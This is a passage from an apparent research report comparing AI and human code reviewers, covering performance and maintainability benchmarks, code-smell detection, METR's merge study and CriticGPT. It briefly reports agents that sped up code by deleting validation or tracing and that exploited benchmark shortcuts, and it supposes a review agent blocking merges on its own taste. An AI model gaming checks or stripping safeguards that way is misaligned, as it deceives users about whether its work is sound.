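There is little direct evidence on how well review agents catch performance defects. The most useful results come from *AACR-Bench*, whose list of 1,505 review comments includes 117 about performance. In one of its tests, from February 2026, models saw only one piece of the diff at a time, along with the pull request's title and description. Their instructions listed performance as one of four things to look for but included no questions about data sizes. The table shows recall by type of defect, with the number of known defects in brackets.

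| Model | Security (53) | Code defects (709) | Performance (117) | Maintainability (626) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3% | 46.4% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.3% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7% | 28.8% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 26.4% | 29.9% | 30.8% | 24.1% |

The models did about as well on performance defects as on ordinary bugs. With 117 cases, the 95% range around Sonnet 4.5's score is roughly 45% to 63%, so the results don't show that performance defects are easier. All five models also helped compile the list, which probably raises their recall. Precision on performance was low, from 9.8% for GPT-5.2 to 20.7% for GLM-4.7, though some comments that didn't match the list may have been right.

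Giving the models extra code didn't help much. When a search tool added three snippets from the repository, Sonnet 4.5's recall on performance defects fell from 53.8% to 48.7%, which is six fewer defects found. The snippets were often irrelevant, and even relevant ones would seldom show how much data the program handles.

The same models did far worse as agents in Claude Code, where they could search the repository themselves. Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 9.3% on performance defects, with a precision of 36.0%, and the other four models had a recall between 2.6% and 8.4%. The instructions probably explain much of this, because they told the agent not to report anything that only might be a problem or that required a judgement call. Read strictly, that excludes most scalability defects, such as the slow loop in the order export, which is a problem only if some account is large. Sonnet 4.5's recall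 fell more on performance defects (by about five-sixths) than on code defects (by less than two-thirds), but the agent found only about ten performance defects, too few for a firm comparison.

Other benchmarks provide almost no evidence on scalability or performance defects. Of the 174 known defects in CR-Bench-v2, two mainly affect performance. GPT-5.2 found one of them, and Pereira and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from this 50% detection rate. They had told the model that selected the bugs to discard performance improvements, so slow code was unlikely to be included.

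Clear examples of real performance defects are also hard to find. Zhang, Guan and colleagues searched more than 10,000 commits in 12 open-source projects and found only 15 that clearly fixed a performance problem involving more than one service, so they planted defects instead.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has better records. Its systems run performance tests on new code and raise an alert when a result worsens. Staff then remove false alarms and trace each real slowdown to the change that caused it. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) used a year of these records, to October 2025, to train three models to predict slowdowns from only the diff and the commit message. The best model, CodeBERT, gave a change that caused a slowdown a higher risk score than one that didn't 69.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.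 CodeBERT is tiny by current standards and ignores everything after the first 512 tokens. The test set contained only 15 slowdowns, so the figure is imprecise. The result suggests that a diff carries some information about speed, but it is weak evidence of how well a current review agent would do.

There is no comparable figure for human reviewers. Performance makes up 7.8% of the comments on *AACR-Bench*'s list, but that list combines 391 comments based on human reviews with 1,114 from models, and the published counts don't show how many of each concern performance. The closest evidence is about how code changes are written rather than how they are reviewed. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that pull requests meant to make code faster, whether written by a person or an agent, usually describe some kind of check but seldom include measurements.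 Reviewers of these changes therefore often have no numbers to examine.

### Fixing slow code is a different task

There is much more evidence on whether models can speed up code already known to be slow. Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, are built from performance improvements that developers made to well-known open-source projects. An agent receives the code from before the improvement and tries to match the speed of the developer's version without breaking anything.

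Models have improved quickly at optimising code. The GSO benchmark has 102 tasks, and an attempt succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the human speedup, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to an update from GSO (2025). Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% by the end of April 2026, compared with 3.9% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models released since then probably do better.

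SWE-fficiency seems to give a gloomier picture. In *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), agents averaged less than 0.23 times the expert speedup across 498 tasks, partly because they struggled to find what to optimise. But that score is a harmonic mean, which a few bad results can dominate. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks and failed one completely, scoring the minimum of 0.001, its average would be

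498 / (497 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33

Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each model's score. On the median task, Opus 4.6 slightly beat the expert, even though its official score was only 0.155.

Chen and colleagues repeatedly timed the developers' own improvements in the SWE-Perf benchmark on four types of machine, and the median change in running time was 0.03%. Only 11 of the 140 improvements passed the benchmark's validity test every time. SWE-Perf measures speed with the projects' existing unit tests, which may be too small to exercise the slow code. The order export's tests have the same weakness.

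Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't prove that a model can review code for performance, because the agent is told from the start that something is slow. It also usually has a script that reproduces the problem, so it can profile the program to see where the time goes, make a change and measure again. A reviewer reading the order export has to suspect the loop before anyone has complained. As Chen and colleagues point out, engineers in real companies also have to work out which part of a large program is worth changing, and these benchmarks often identify that part for the agent.

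Models can sometimes predict how many resources a program will use from its code alone. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, trained a small model to predict memory use. On solutions to programming-contest problems, the rank correlation between its predictions and actual memory use was above 0.9. Contest solutions are short and self-contained, so nearly everything that determines their memory use is in the code, while much of what determines a web application's memory use is in its database.

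### What running the code adds

A reviewer that can run the order export can create an account with 20,000 orders, request the file and count the queries instead of estimating them. Counting is better than timing here because the count is the same on every machine, while timings can vary from run to run. The developers' improvements in GSO typically halved the running time, but some were slower than the original code in at least one of the repeat runs by Chen and colleagues.

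Detecting lock contention and blocking calls requires a load test, which simulates many users at once. A profiler helps find the cause of unexplained slowness and can expose problems that static analysers have no rules for. *MOA* (2026) used profiles of three operating-system services to find 13 confirmed kinds of wasteful memory use. Clang-Tidy, a common analyser for C and C++, had no performance rule for nine of them, because those nine appear only when the parts of a program are combined or run.

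The planted defects show how often agents go wrong without measurements. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested three agent programs, each with GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and scored each attempt by how much of the lost speed it recovered:

score = 100 × (slow time − repaired time) / (slow time − original time)

The best combination averaged 42.0. Of the 982 attempts that scored zero, 48.7% were correct changes that made the application no faster. Agents improved code that wasn't holding anything up. If a part of a program accounts for a share p of the total time and someone makes it s times faster, then

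new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose the order export spends 40 seconds waiting for queries and 0.02 seconds formatting text. Making the formatting ten times faster would cut the total time by less than 0.05%. A reviewer that criticizes the formatting but overlooks the queries misses the cause of nearly all the delay.

The agents could have run the load test, but their instructions didn't tell them to measure anything. When the researchers gave Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max a profiling tool, its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. On a hotel-booking application, the agent had scored zero in two of three earlier attempts after mistaking frequent calls between services for the main problem. With the profiler, it compared two versions under load, measured 22.2 seconds for one and 10.8 milliseconds for the other, traced the delay to a shared database, and scored 88.8. But the profiler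 results come from a single run, and the agent did worse with the tool on two of the seven applications.

Speed measurements need correctness tests alongside them, because an agent can make code faster by removing necessary checks. Deleting the login check from the order export, for example, would save a little time. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some large speedups came from agents exploiting shortcuts in the benchmark. Some agents in the planted-defect study removed tracing or validation to save time.

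Mozilla spends about $1.56 million a year on infrastructure for its performance tests, and often tests several changes together to save money. Sayedsalehi and colleagues simulated a system that uses their models' risk scores to test risky changes sooner and in smaller groups. The best version ran 32.4% fewer tests and identified the change responsible for a slowdown about as quickly on average. A review agent could do a similar job by requesting a test with a large account when the export might be too slow.

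### False alarms about speed that doesn't matter

Almost any code could be faster, so a reviewer can always find something to say about speed. Some of the comments that *AACR-Bench* treats as correct are trivial or wrong, even though experienced engineers checked them, and a reviewer that sensibly leaves them out loses recall. One is a suggestion to loop over a list by reference in C++ to avoid copying each item, which the code already does. Another is an objection to a line that prints a message to the log.

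Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented that a payment program might be copying a card number unnecessarily, and the benchmark marks this comment as incorrect. Even if it had been right, it would hardly have mattered. If a copy takes 50 nanoseconds, a company that processes a million payments a day would save about 1.5 seconds of computing time a month by removing it, which is less time than a developer would spend reading the comment.

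Slowdowns are also rare, which makes high precision difficult. In Mozilla's test period, 15 of 2,847 changes caused a confirmed slowdown. A reviewer that caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other changes would raise about 10 correct warnings and 142 false ones, a precision of about 7%.

The calculations that the criteria require can screen out some of these warnings. A reviewer that has to fill in "cost at the largest expected size" for the card number would write 50 nanoseconds per payment, and a simple rule could drop the comment before a developer saw it. A comment about the order export's loop would easily pass the same rule, provided the reviewer knew about the wholesale customer.

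## Maintainability defects

Most defects that human reviewers find make code harder to understand or change without visibly affecting what the program does. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine code reviews in companies and 23 by students, and about 75% were of this kind. In *AACR-Bench*, 626 of the 1,505 defects (42%) concern maintainability or readability. Models identified most of the 1,505, so this share isn't directly comparable to the 75%.

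Anyone can measure the delay from a slow query, but it is harder to tell whether a function is badly placed or how much harm that does. A review agent therefore needs a more precise definition of a maintainability defect than "bad design".

### Coupling and cohesion

The most useful terms for describing maintainability defects are coupling and cohesion, which come from *Structured Design* (1974) by Wayne Stevens, Glenford Myers and Larry Constantine. The paper describes how to divide a program into modules, which are separately named parts such as files or classes. Coupling is how strongly one module depends on another, and cohesion is how closely the contents of a single module belong together. When coupling is low and cohesion is high, a programmer can change one module without having to understand the rest.

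Stevens, Myers and Constantine considered a connection worse if it reached inside the other module instead of using that module as a whole, or if it passed instructions instead of plain data. Myers later expanded this into six kinds of coupling. The table lists them from worst to mildest, with examples from the shop.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One module relies on the inner workings of another | The export reads billing's private table and assumes that 3 means paid |
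| Common | Several modules read and change the same global data | Checkout and billing both change a global "current order" |
| External | Modules rely on a format or protocol fixed outside the program | Two modules each read the card company's message format |
| Control | One module tells another how to do its job | The export passes billing a flag that switches off its tax calculation |
| Stamp | One module passes a whole record when the other needs only part of it | The export passes billing a full customer record to look up one account |
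| Data | One module passes only the values that the other needs | The export passes billing an account number |

The order export belongs in the top row. This version avoids the problem by asking billing for the answer:

```python
# in billing.py
def paid_order_ids(account_id):
    rows = db.all(
        "SELECT order_id FROM billing_ledger WHERE account_id = ? AND state = ?",
        account_id, PAID)
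    return {row.order_id for row in rows}

# in the export
paid = billing.paid_order_ids(account_id)
```

The export still depends on billing, but only weakly. If the billing team renumbers its states and updates the constant `PAID`, the export keeps working.

Besides coupling, maintainability defects include duplication, needless complexity and misplaced responsibility. Duplication means that the same rule exists in two places. The export multiplies price by quantity, so if checkout already has a function for an order's total, the two will produce different totals once the shop introduces a discount code. Needless complexity is structure that nothing uses yet, such as a plug-in system for export formats when the request was for one spreadsheet. Misplaced responsibility means that a rule is in the wrong module. The rule for whether an order counts as paid belongs in billing, but the original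 export has its own copy.

### Criteria that a reviewer can check

The criterion "follows good design" has the same weakness as "the code is efficient". A better criterion would require the reviewer to give a list or a name that someone else can check.

| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| Follows good design | Every module, table and outside service that the change newly depends on is public or on the team's allowed list |
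| Doesn't repeat existing code | For each new function, the reviewer has searched the repository and names the closest existing one |
| Is simple | Every new option, parameter and layer has a use in this change |
| Is in the right place | Rules about prices, payments and permissions appear only in the modules that own them |
| Is easy to change | For one likely future change, the reviewer lists the files that somebody would have to edit |

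For the order export, the reviewer applies the first criterion and lists three tables: `orders`, `order_items` and `billing_ledger`. It then looks up each table's owner and finds that `billing_ledger` is private to billing.

The last criterion takes the most judgement, because the reviewer has to guess what will change. A team can help by using REVIEW.md to list likely changes, such as new payment states, a second currency or a move to another database.

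### What metrics measure

Existing software can score maintainability without a model. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of branches and loops plus one. Fan-out counts the other classes that a class depends on. The Maintainability Index combines several such measures into one score.

None of these would flag the order export. Its cyclomatic complexity is about 3, and a common threshold for concern is 10. Its dependency on billing is in the text of a database query, so a tool that counts imported modules or classes will miss it. Fan-out isn't very sensitive even to the coupling it measures. Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, tightened the coupling in Java classes and measured fan-out before and after. Fan-out rose, but the effect size was small.

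Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, avoid the Maintainability Index because a single score hides which problem is getting worse. They use two measures instead. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

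erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 12, for a total of 120. A new function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200, so adding it brings the erosion to 200/320, or 0.63. A programmer could reduce the erosion to zero by splitting the new function into three pieces below the threshold, even if this made the coupling worse because each piece relied on the inner workings of the other two.

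Reviewers can still use metrics to decide what to question. If a change raises a function's complexity from 9 to 16, the reviewer can ask why the new branches belong there.

### How well models detect coupling

Models are far better at confirming coupling than at discovering it. Saad and colleagues rewrote Java classes that received a helper object from outside so that they created a specific one themselves, which ties the two classes together. They then mixed these classes with unrelated ones and gave models three tasks. Seven experienced developers and researchers did a sample of these tasks. The table gives average F1 scores when 70% to 90% of the classes were unrelated.

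| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named pair of classes is tightly coupled | 0.997 | 0.989 (GPT-5 Nano) |
| Find every class that is tightly coupled to a named one | 0.823 | 0.733 (DeepSeek-R1 70B) |
| Find all the tightly coupled pairs | 0.483 | 0.377 (DeepSeek-R1 70B) |

People found the open search hard too. Ten classes contain 45 possible pairs and 40 contain 780, so anyone checking them one by one will probably give up. The models apparently stopped early as well, since the 70B model's reasoning in the open search mentioned only about 61% of the classes it had received when 90% of them were unrelated.

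The five models were small or cheap even by 2025 standards, and each figure for people is based on at most seven tasks. The researchers also removed the method bodies, where most real coupling would be. A current model with search tools would presumably do better at all three tasks, but the gap between confirming and discovering is so large that it probably still exists. That gap is a reason to prefer criteria that name the modules to check over a general request to look for coupling.

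### Code smells

A code smell is a surface sign that a design may be poor, such as a very long function. *Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on nine smells in 30 open-source Java projects. For each smell, the models answered four questions based on a textbook description. The ground truth came from 76 final-year students, and at least two of them rated each of the 268 candidates.

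The models look less impressive when compared with a reviewer that flags every candidate. If P of N candidates have the smell, that reviewer has perfect recall and an F1 of 2P / (N + P). The last column of the table gives this F1, calculated from the students' ratings.

| Smell | Meaning | Best model's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data class | A class that holds data but does almost nothing | 0.89 | 0.74 |
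| Large class | A class with too many responsibilities | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Intensive coupling | A method that relies heavily on one or a few other classes | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Feature envy | A method that uses other classes' contents more than its own | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dispersed coupling | A method that relies a little on many other classes | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Long method | A method that is too long or does too much | 0.87 | 0.91 |
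| Long parameter list | A method that needs too many inputs | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun surgery | One change forces small edits in many places | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Refused bequest | A class that ignores most of what it inherits | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Only three of the nine results beat flagging every candidate, and the result for intensive coupling barely does. The high F1 scores come largely from the sample, in which 59% of the candidates had the smell. In an ordinary pull request that share would be far lower, and so would precision. Choosing the best of four models for each smell also makes the results look better than any single model's, since no model was best for every smell. On feature envy, Llama 3.3 scored 0.71 and GPT-5 mini 0.11.

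Static analysers did better than every model on four code smells, including dispersed coupling and shotgun surgery, while the models did better on the other five. Souza and colleagues also had four models and two analysers vote on each smell. The vote reached an F1 of 0.80 for dispersed coupling, higher than any single detector, but did worse than the best single detector on feature envy, intensive coupling, long parameter lists and refused bequest.

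Results on real pull requests aren't encouraging either, though the models tested are about a year old. When the five models in *AACR-Bench* saw only the diff, between 3% and 7% of their maintainability comments matched the benchmark's list, compared with 10% to 18% of their comments about code defects. Some of the unmatched comments were probably fair, because almost any change contains something that could be tidied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent in Claude Code, had a precision of 38% but found only 11% of the known maintainability defects. It was instructed to skip general concerns about code quality, so the low recall is partly deliberate.

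Comments that the benchmark counts as correct can differ little from those it counts as incorrect. In one pull request to the chat program Cherry Studio, a comment that a translation key breaks the naming pattern of its neighbours counts as correct. A comment that the author should delete an icon's leftover, functionless attributes for cleaner code counts as incorrect. Many experienced developers would judge the two the other way round.

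### How far experts agree

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that "good design", "maintainability" and "readability" have no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to build a reliable benchmark for them. If experts disagree about these qualities, a model can't agree with all of them.

Raters agree especially poorly on overall impressions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine people rated pieces of code for readability. Their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

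That is low, but it doesn't mean that readability is purely a matter of taste. If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.23 and nine raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.73. Averaging therefore gives a fairly clear picture of the nine raters' shared view of readability. But a pull request usually gets only one or two reviewers, and their individual preferences will obscure much of that shared view.

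More specific questions produce better agreement. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025), two people checked problems that static analysers had flagged and agreed on 91% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The paper treats this as evidence of low agreement, but most researchers would call that kappa strong. The study excluded structural smells and naming, where people may well disagree most.

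In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), people judged whether 115 patches were valid. They were unanimous on 81 and had to discuss the other 34. A model judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 34 disputed patches (41%) but only 8 of the 81 clear ones (10%). On nine patches, the judge and the people differed over whether to accept changes that went beyond the problem, which is a maintainability question. The experts in CR-Bench-v2 also often disagreed, but about whether comments were useful.

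LLM judges that count quality problems agree only moderately with people. Li and colleagues, who compared one agent with a group of specialists, also built 18 LLM judges, one for each aspect of quality. Two researchers counted the problems in 100 patches by hand, and the judges' counts correlated with the researchers' average counts at between 0.395 and 0.684. Judges this accurate can detect a large average difference between two systems, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether an individual pull request is good enough.

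### Patches that pass their tests but not their review

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how often maintainers would accept code that a benchmark counts as correct. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not know who or what had written each patch.

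The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats that as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, so it counts a raw acceptance rate of 34% as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

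The gap doesn't measure maintainability alone, because some patches were rejected for not fixing the problem or for breaking something else. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now patches that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models of the time.

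METR's maintainers ignored missing tests, which made approval easier for the agents. But the agents had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the share of rejected patches may be quite different now.

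The 68% acceptance rate may matter as much as the main result. Maintainers of the same projects had once merged these patches, but current maintainers rejected about one in three. Many of the rejections were close calls, since the maintainers rated around 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. A review agent that blocks merges based on its own view of quality would presumably stop a lot of code that another competent reviewer would accept.

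### Code quality over repeated changes

A single patch rarely makes a program hard to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues therefore had agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages, with each stage adding a feature to the agent's own earlier code. The agents had access to the new requirements and the existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the hidden tests. One program, a source code search tool, handles only Python at first, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite it twice.

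Structural erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. By the last stage, the programs had an average of 23.7 functions with a complexity of at least 10, up from 3.6. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects in the same way.

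| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' code, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful patterns | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The verbosity figures probably overstate the difference between agents and people, because the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code that agents had written. A list based on people's bad habits might favour the agents. The erosion figures don't have this problem, but erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

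In the last row, a list of patterns to avoid brought GPT-5.5 close to the human average for verbosity and below it for erosion. However, the share of stages where the model passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a drop of 11 stages that could partly be chance. With the list, most models' code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

The study tested instructions for the model writing the code, not a separate reviewer. A reviewer that reads one diff at a time might well approve each step, since an eighth option handled like the other seven looks consistent. The duplication figures support this worry, as duplicated structure grew by 96% over the runs while the density of individual wasteful patterns hardly changed. To catch that kind of decay, the reviewer has to compare the new lines with the existing code, as the criterion about naming the closest existing function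 requires.

### Taste, and the cost of the next change

One could argue from this disagreement that maintainability findings are just preferences. If maintainers reject a third of the code that their own projects accepted, an author has little reason to rewrite working code because a model flags its structure.

People who count bad structure as a defect usually argue that its consequences don't depend on anyone's taste. If the order export reads billing's private table, somebody may have to repair the export each time that table changes, and researchers can count the files edited, the hours spent and the bugs introduced.

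Studies haven't always supported the textbook claim that code smells make software harder to maintain. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Dag Sjøberg and colleagues (2013) hired six developers to make the same changes to four functionally equivalent Java systems, and timed their work on each file. After they adjusted for file size and number of changes, none of the 12 smells was associated with significantly more effort. With only six developers, the study could have missed modest effects, but its result is a good reason not to let smells block a merge.

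For agents, the best measurement of later cost is again from Orlanski and colleagues. The average cost of a stage grew 2.2-fold from the first to the last, even though the agents were changing a much smaller share of the code by then. Worse structure may explain some of the increase, but a larger program takes more reading whatever its design, and the later features may have been harder. In EvoClaw, an earlier benchmark that Orlanski and colleagues cite, agents' code was carried forward across 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. EvoClaw didn't measure code quality, so it also can't show how much of the decline came from worse structure.

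A better experiment would start with two versions of a program that behave identically, one with the suspected defect and one without. Agents would make the same change to each version many times, and researchers would compare the cost and the number of failures. Sjøberg and colleagues had only six developers, probably because hiring them is expensive, but an agent can repeat a small change for a few dollars. The shop could run this test on the order export in an afternoon by asking an agent to renumber the billing states in each version repeatedly and counting how often the spreadsheet came out wrong.

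## Model reviewers compared with human reviewers

Human reviewers are the obvious standard for a review agent, but human review varies widely. Four trained people who spend days on a thousand lines of code will find defects that one busy developer skimming the diff will miss.

### How many defects people find

The highest figures come from formal inspections, which IBM developed in the 1970s. Fagan describes the procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Each member of a team of about four first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and one member, usually the programmer, talks through every piece of logic and every branch while the others look for errors. A moderator, preferably from another project, records each error, keeps the team from redesigning the program during the meeting, and later checks that the programmer has fixed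 every error.

At the insurance company Aetna, three to five people inspected the design and the code of a 4,439-line program in this way. The two inspections together found 82% of all the errors discovered by the time the program had been in use for six months, and testing found the other 18%. The true share may be lower, because the total excludes errors that nobody noticed.

Inspections are slow. For systems software, Fagan advised teams to plan on 125 lines an hour when preparing alone and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on a thousand lines. Fagan also limited sessions to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that. The Aetna team inspected its code more than three times as fast, so the right speed depends on the software. Still, a developer who approves a 1,000-line pull request in 20 minutes is reading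 at 20 times Fagan's meeting rate.

Most companies now use a lighter process and keep each change small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examines 9 million reviewed changes at Google, where a change typically had one reviewer and went through quick rounds of comments. It cites earlier research across several companies and open-source projects in which two was the best number of reviewers for finding defects.

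A detection rate for this kind of review is hard to give because nobody records what the reviewer missed. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), a former manager of engineering teams, attempted a rough estimate for one team's open-source repository. Cate had Claude agents study 4,176 comments by the team's twelve strongest reviewers and turn the recurring complaints into 57 checks. The agents then applied these checks to about 500 pull requests from the previous six weeks, as the first reviewer saw them. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the changes they reviewed, with a median of around 20%.

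The human reviewers were also inconsistent. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem on one pull request but let the same problem through on another. Because 92% of the pull requests had only one human reviewer, no other person was likely to catch it.

Many of the missed problems were minor, though. The agents checked what later happened to 345 of them and found that bug fixes had touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, too short to show the harm a poor design can cause. The 20% and the 82% measure very different things, because Fagan counted errors that made a program malfunction or depart from its specification, while many of Cate's checks concern style and missing tests.

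### What else people get from review

Developers value review for finding defects, but many of their comments are about other things. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers also classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), open-source reviewers leave an average of two or three comments per request. If 14% of those comments also concerned defects, reviewers would leave roughly one comment about a defect for every three requests.

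The main obstacle in code review is understanding the change. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper. A member of the shop's billing team would probably recognise `billing_ledger` in the order export at once, while a new colleague might spend an hour on the code and comment only on the variable names.

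Review also spreads knowledge. Bacchelli and Bird found that authors learn conventions from their reviewers, and reviewers learn about parts of the program they have never worked on. They also found that some authors add a mailing list as an optional reviewer just to tell the team about upcoming changes. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its original purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand.

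A review agent can flag code that is hard to follow, but it can't make a second person familiar with that code. If an agent alone reviews the order export, nobody on the billing team learns that another part of the shop now reads the team's table. Comparing reviewers only by the defects they find leaves out this loss of shared knowledge.

### Why fair comparisons are rare

To compare people and models on defects, researchers need both to review the same changes, with a ground truth that favours neither. Suppose a set of changes contains ten defects. People find four of them and a model finds five, including two that the people also found. The recall of each depends on who compiled the list:

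| Defects on the list | People's recall | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|
| The four that people found | 100% | 50% |
| The five that the model found | 40% | 100% |
| The seven that either found | 57% | 71% |
| All ten | 40% | 50% |

Benchmarks made from human comments, such as c-CRAB by Zhang and colleagues, correspond to the first row, and lists compiled mainly from model findings correspond to the second. Benchmarks with planted defects come closest to the last row.

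Human and model reviewers also need to be compared under similar conditions. In ordinary work, people stop reading when they run out of time, and they don't write down everything they notice. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers settled questions with the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases, and a benchmark built from written comments leaves out those conversations. In a laboratory, people have plenty of time, but they are reading a stranger's code, so they lose their main advantage over a model, their knowledge of the program.

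### CriticGPT

OpenAI ran the first large comparison in 2024, for a reason that had little to do with pull requests. It trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which contractors rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate highly. The method breaks down if the contractors can't tell good code from bad. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read code written by ChatGPT and point out its errors:

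1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and described the bug as if reporting it in code review. OpenAI asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings covered whether the critique caught the bug, left out anything serious, invented problems or fussed over trivial ones.
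3. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict these ratings, and OpenAI trained the critic to score well with it.

Most of the training data contained inserted bugs because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew what was wrong with the code. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse.

OpenAI also added a search step. Each critique quotes passages from the code and comments on them. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

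predicted rating + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. OpenAI could therefore trade precision for recall without retraining the model.

For the comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

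CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. On naturally occurring errors, the judges preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The choice of bugs doesn't seem to explain the models' lead, because contractors had picked inserted bugs that a model sometimes missed, and a person had already noticed the natural errors.

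McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse. The contractors wrote short critiques with fewer comments, which the researchers considered the most important cause. The contractors also often didn't know the Python library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers believed that some people could outperform the models. Because the study compared CriticGPT with OpenAI's contractors, who were reviewing unfamiliar code, it provides little evidence about how the model compares with a developer who has maintained a program for years.

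The models reported far more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than human reviewers did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but its rate was still high.

### People and CriticGPT together

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments but added new ones less often. Their final critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but with fewer invented bugs. The model did most of the detection, and people mostly removed false findings. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that contractors with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, a modest benefit given that 50% would mean none.

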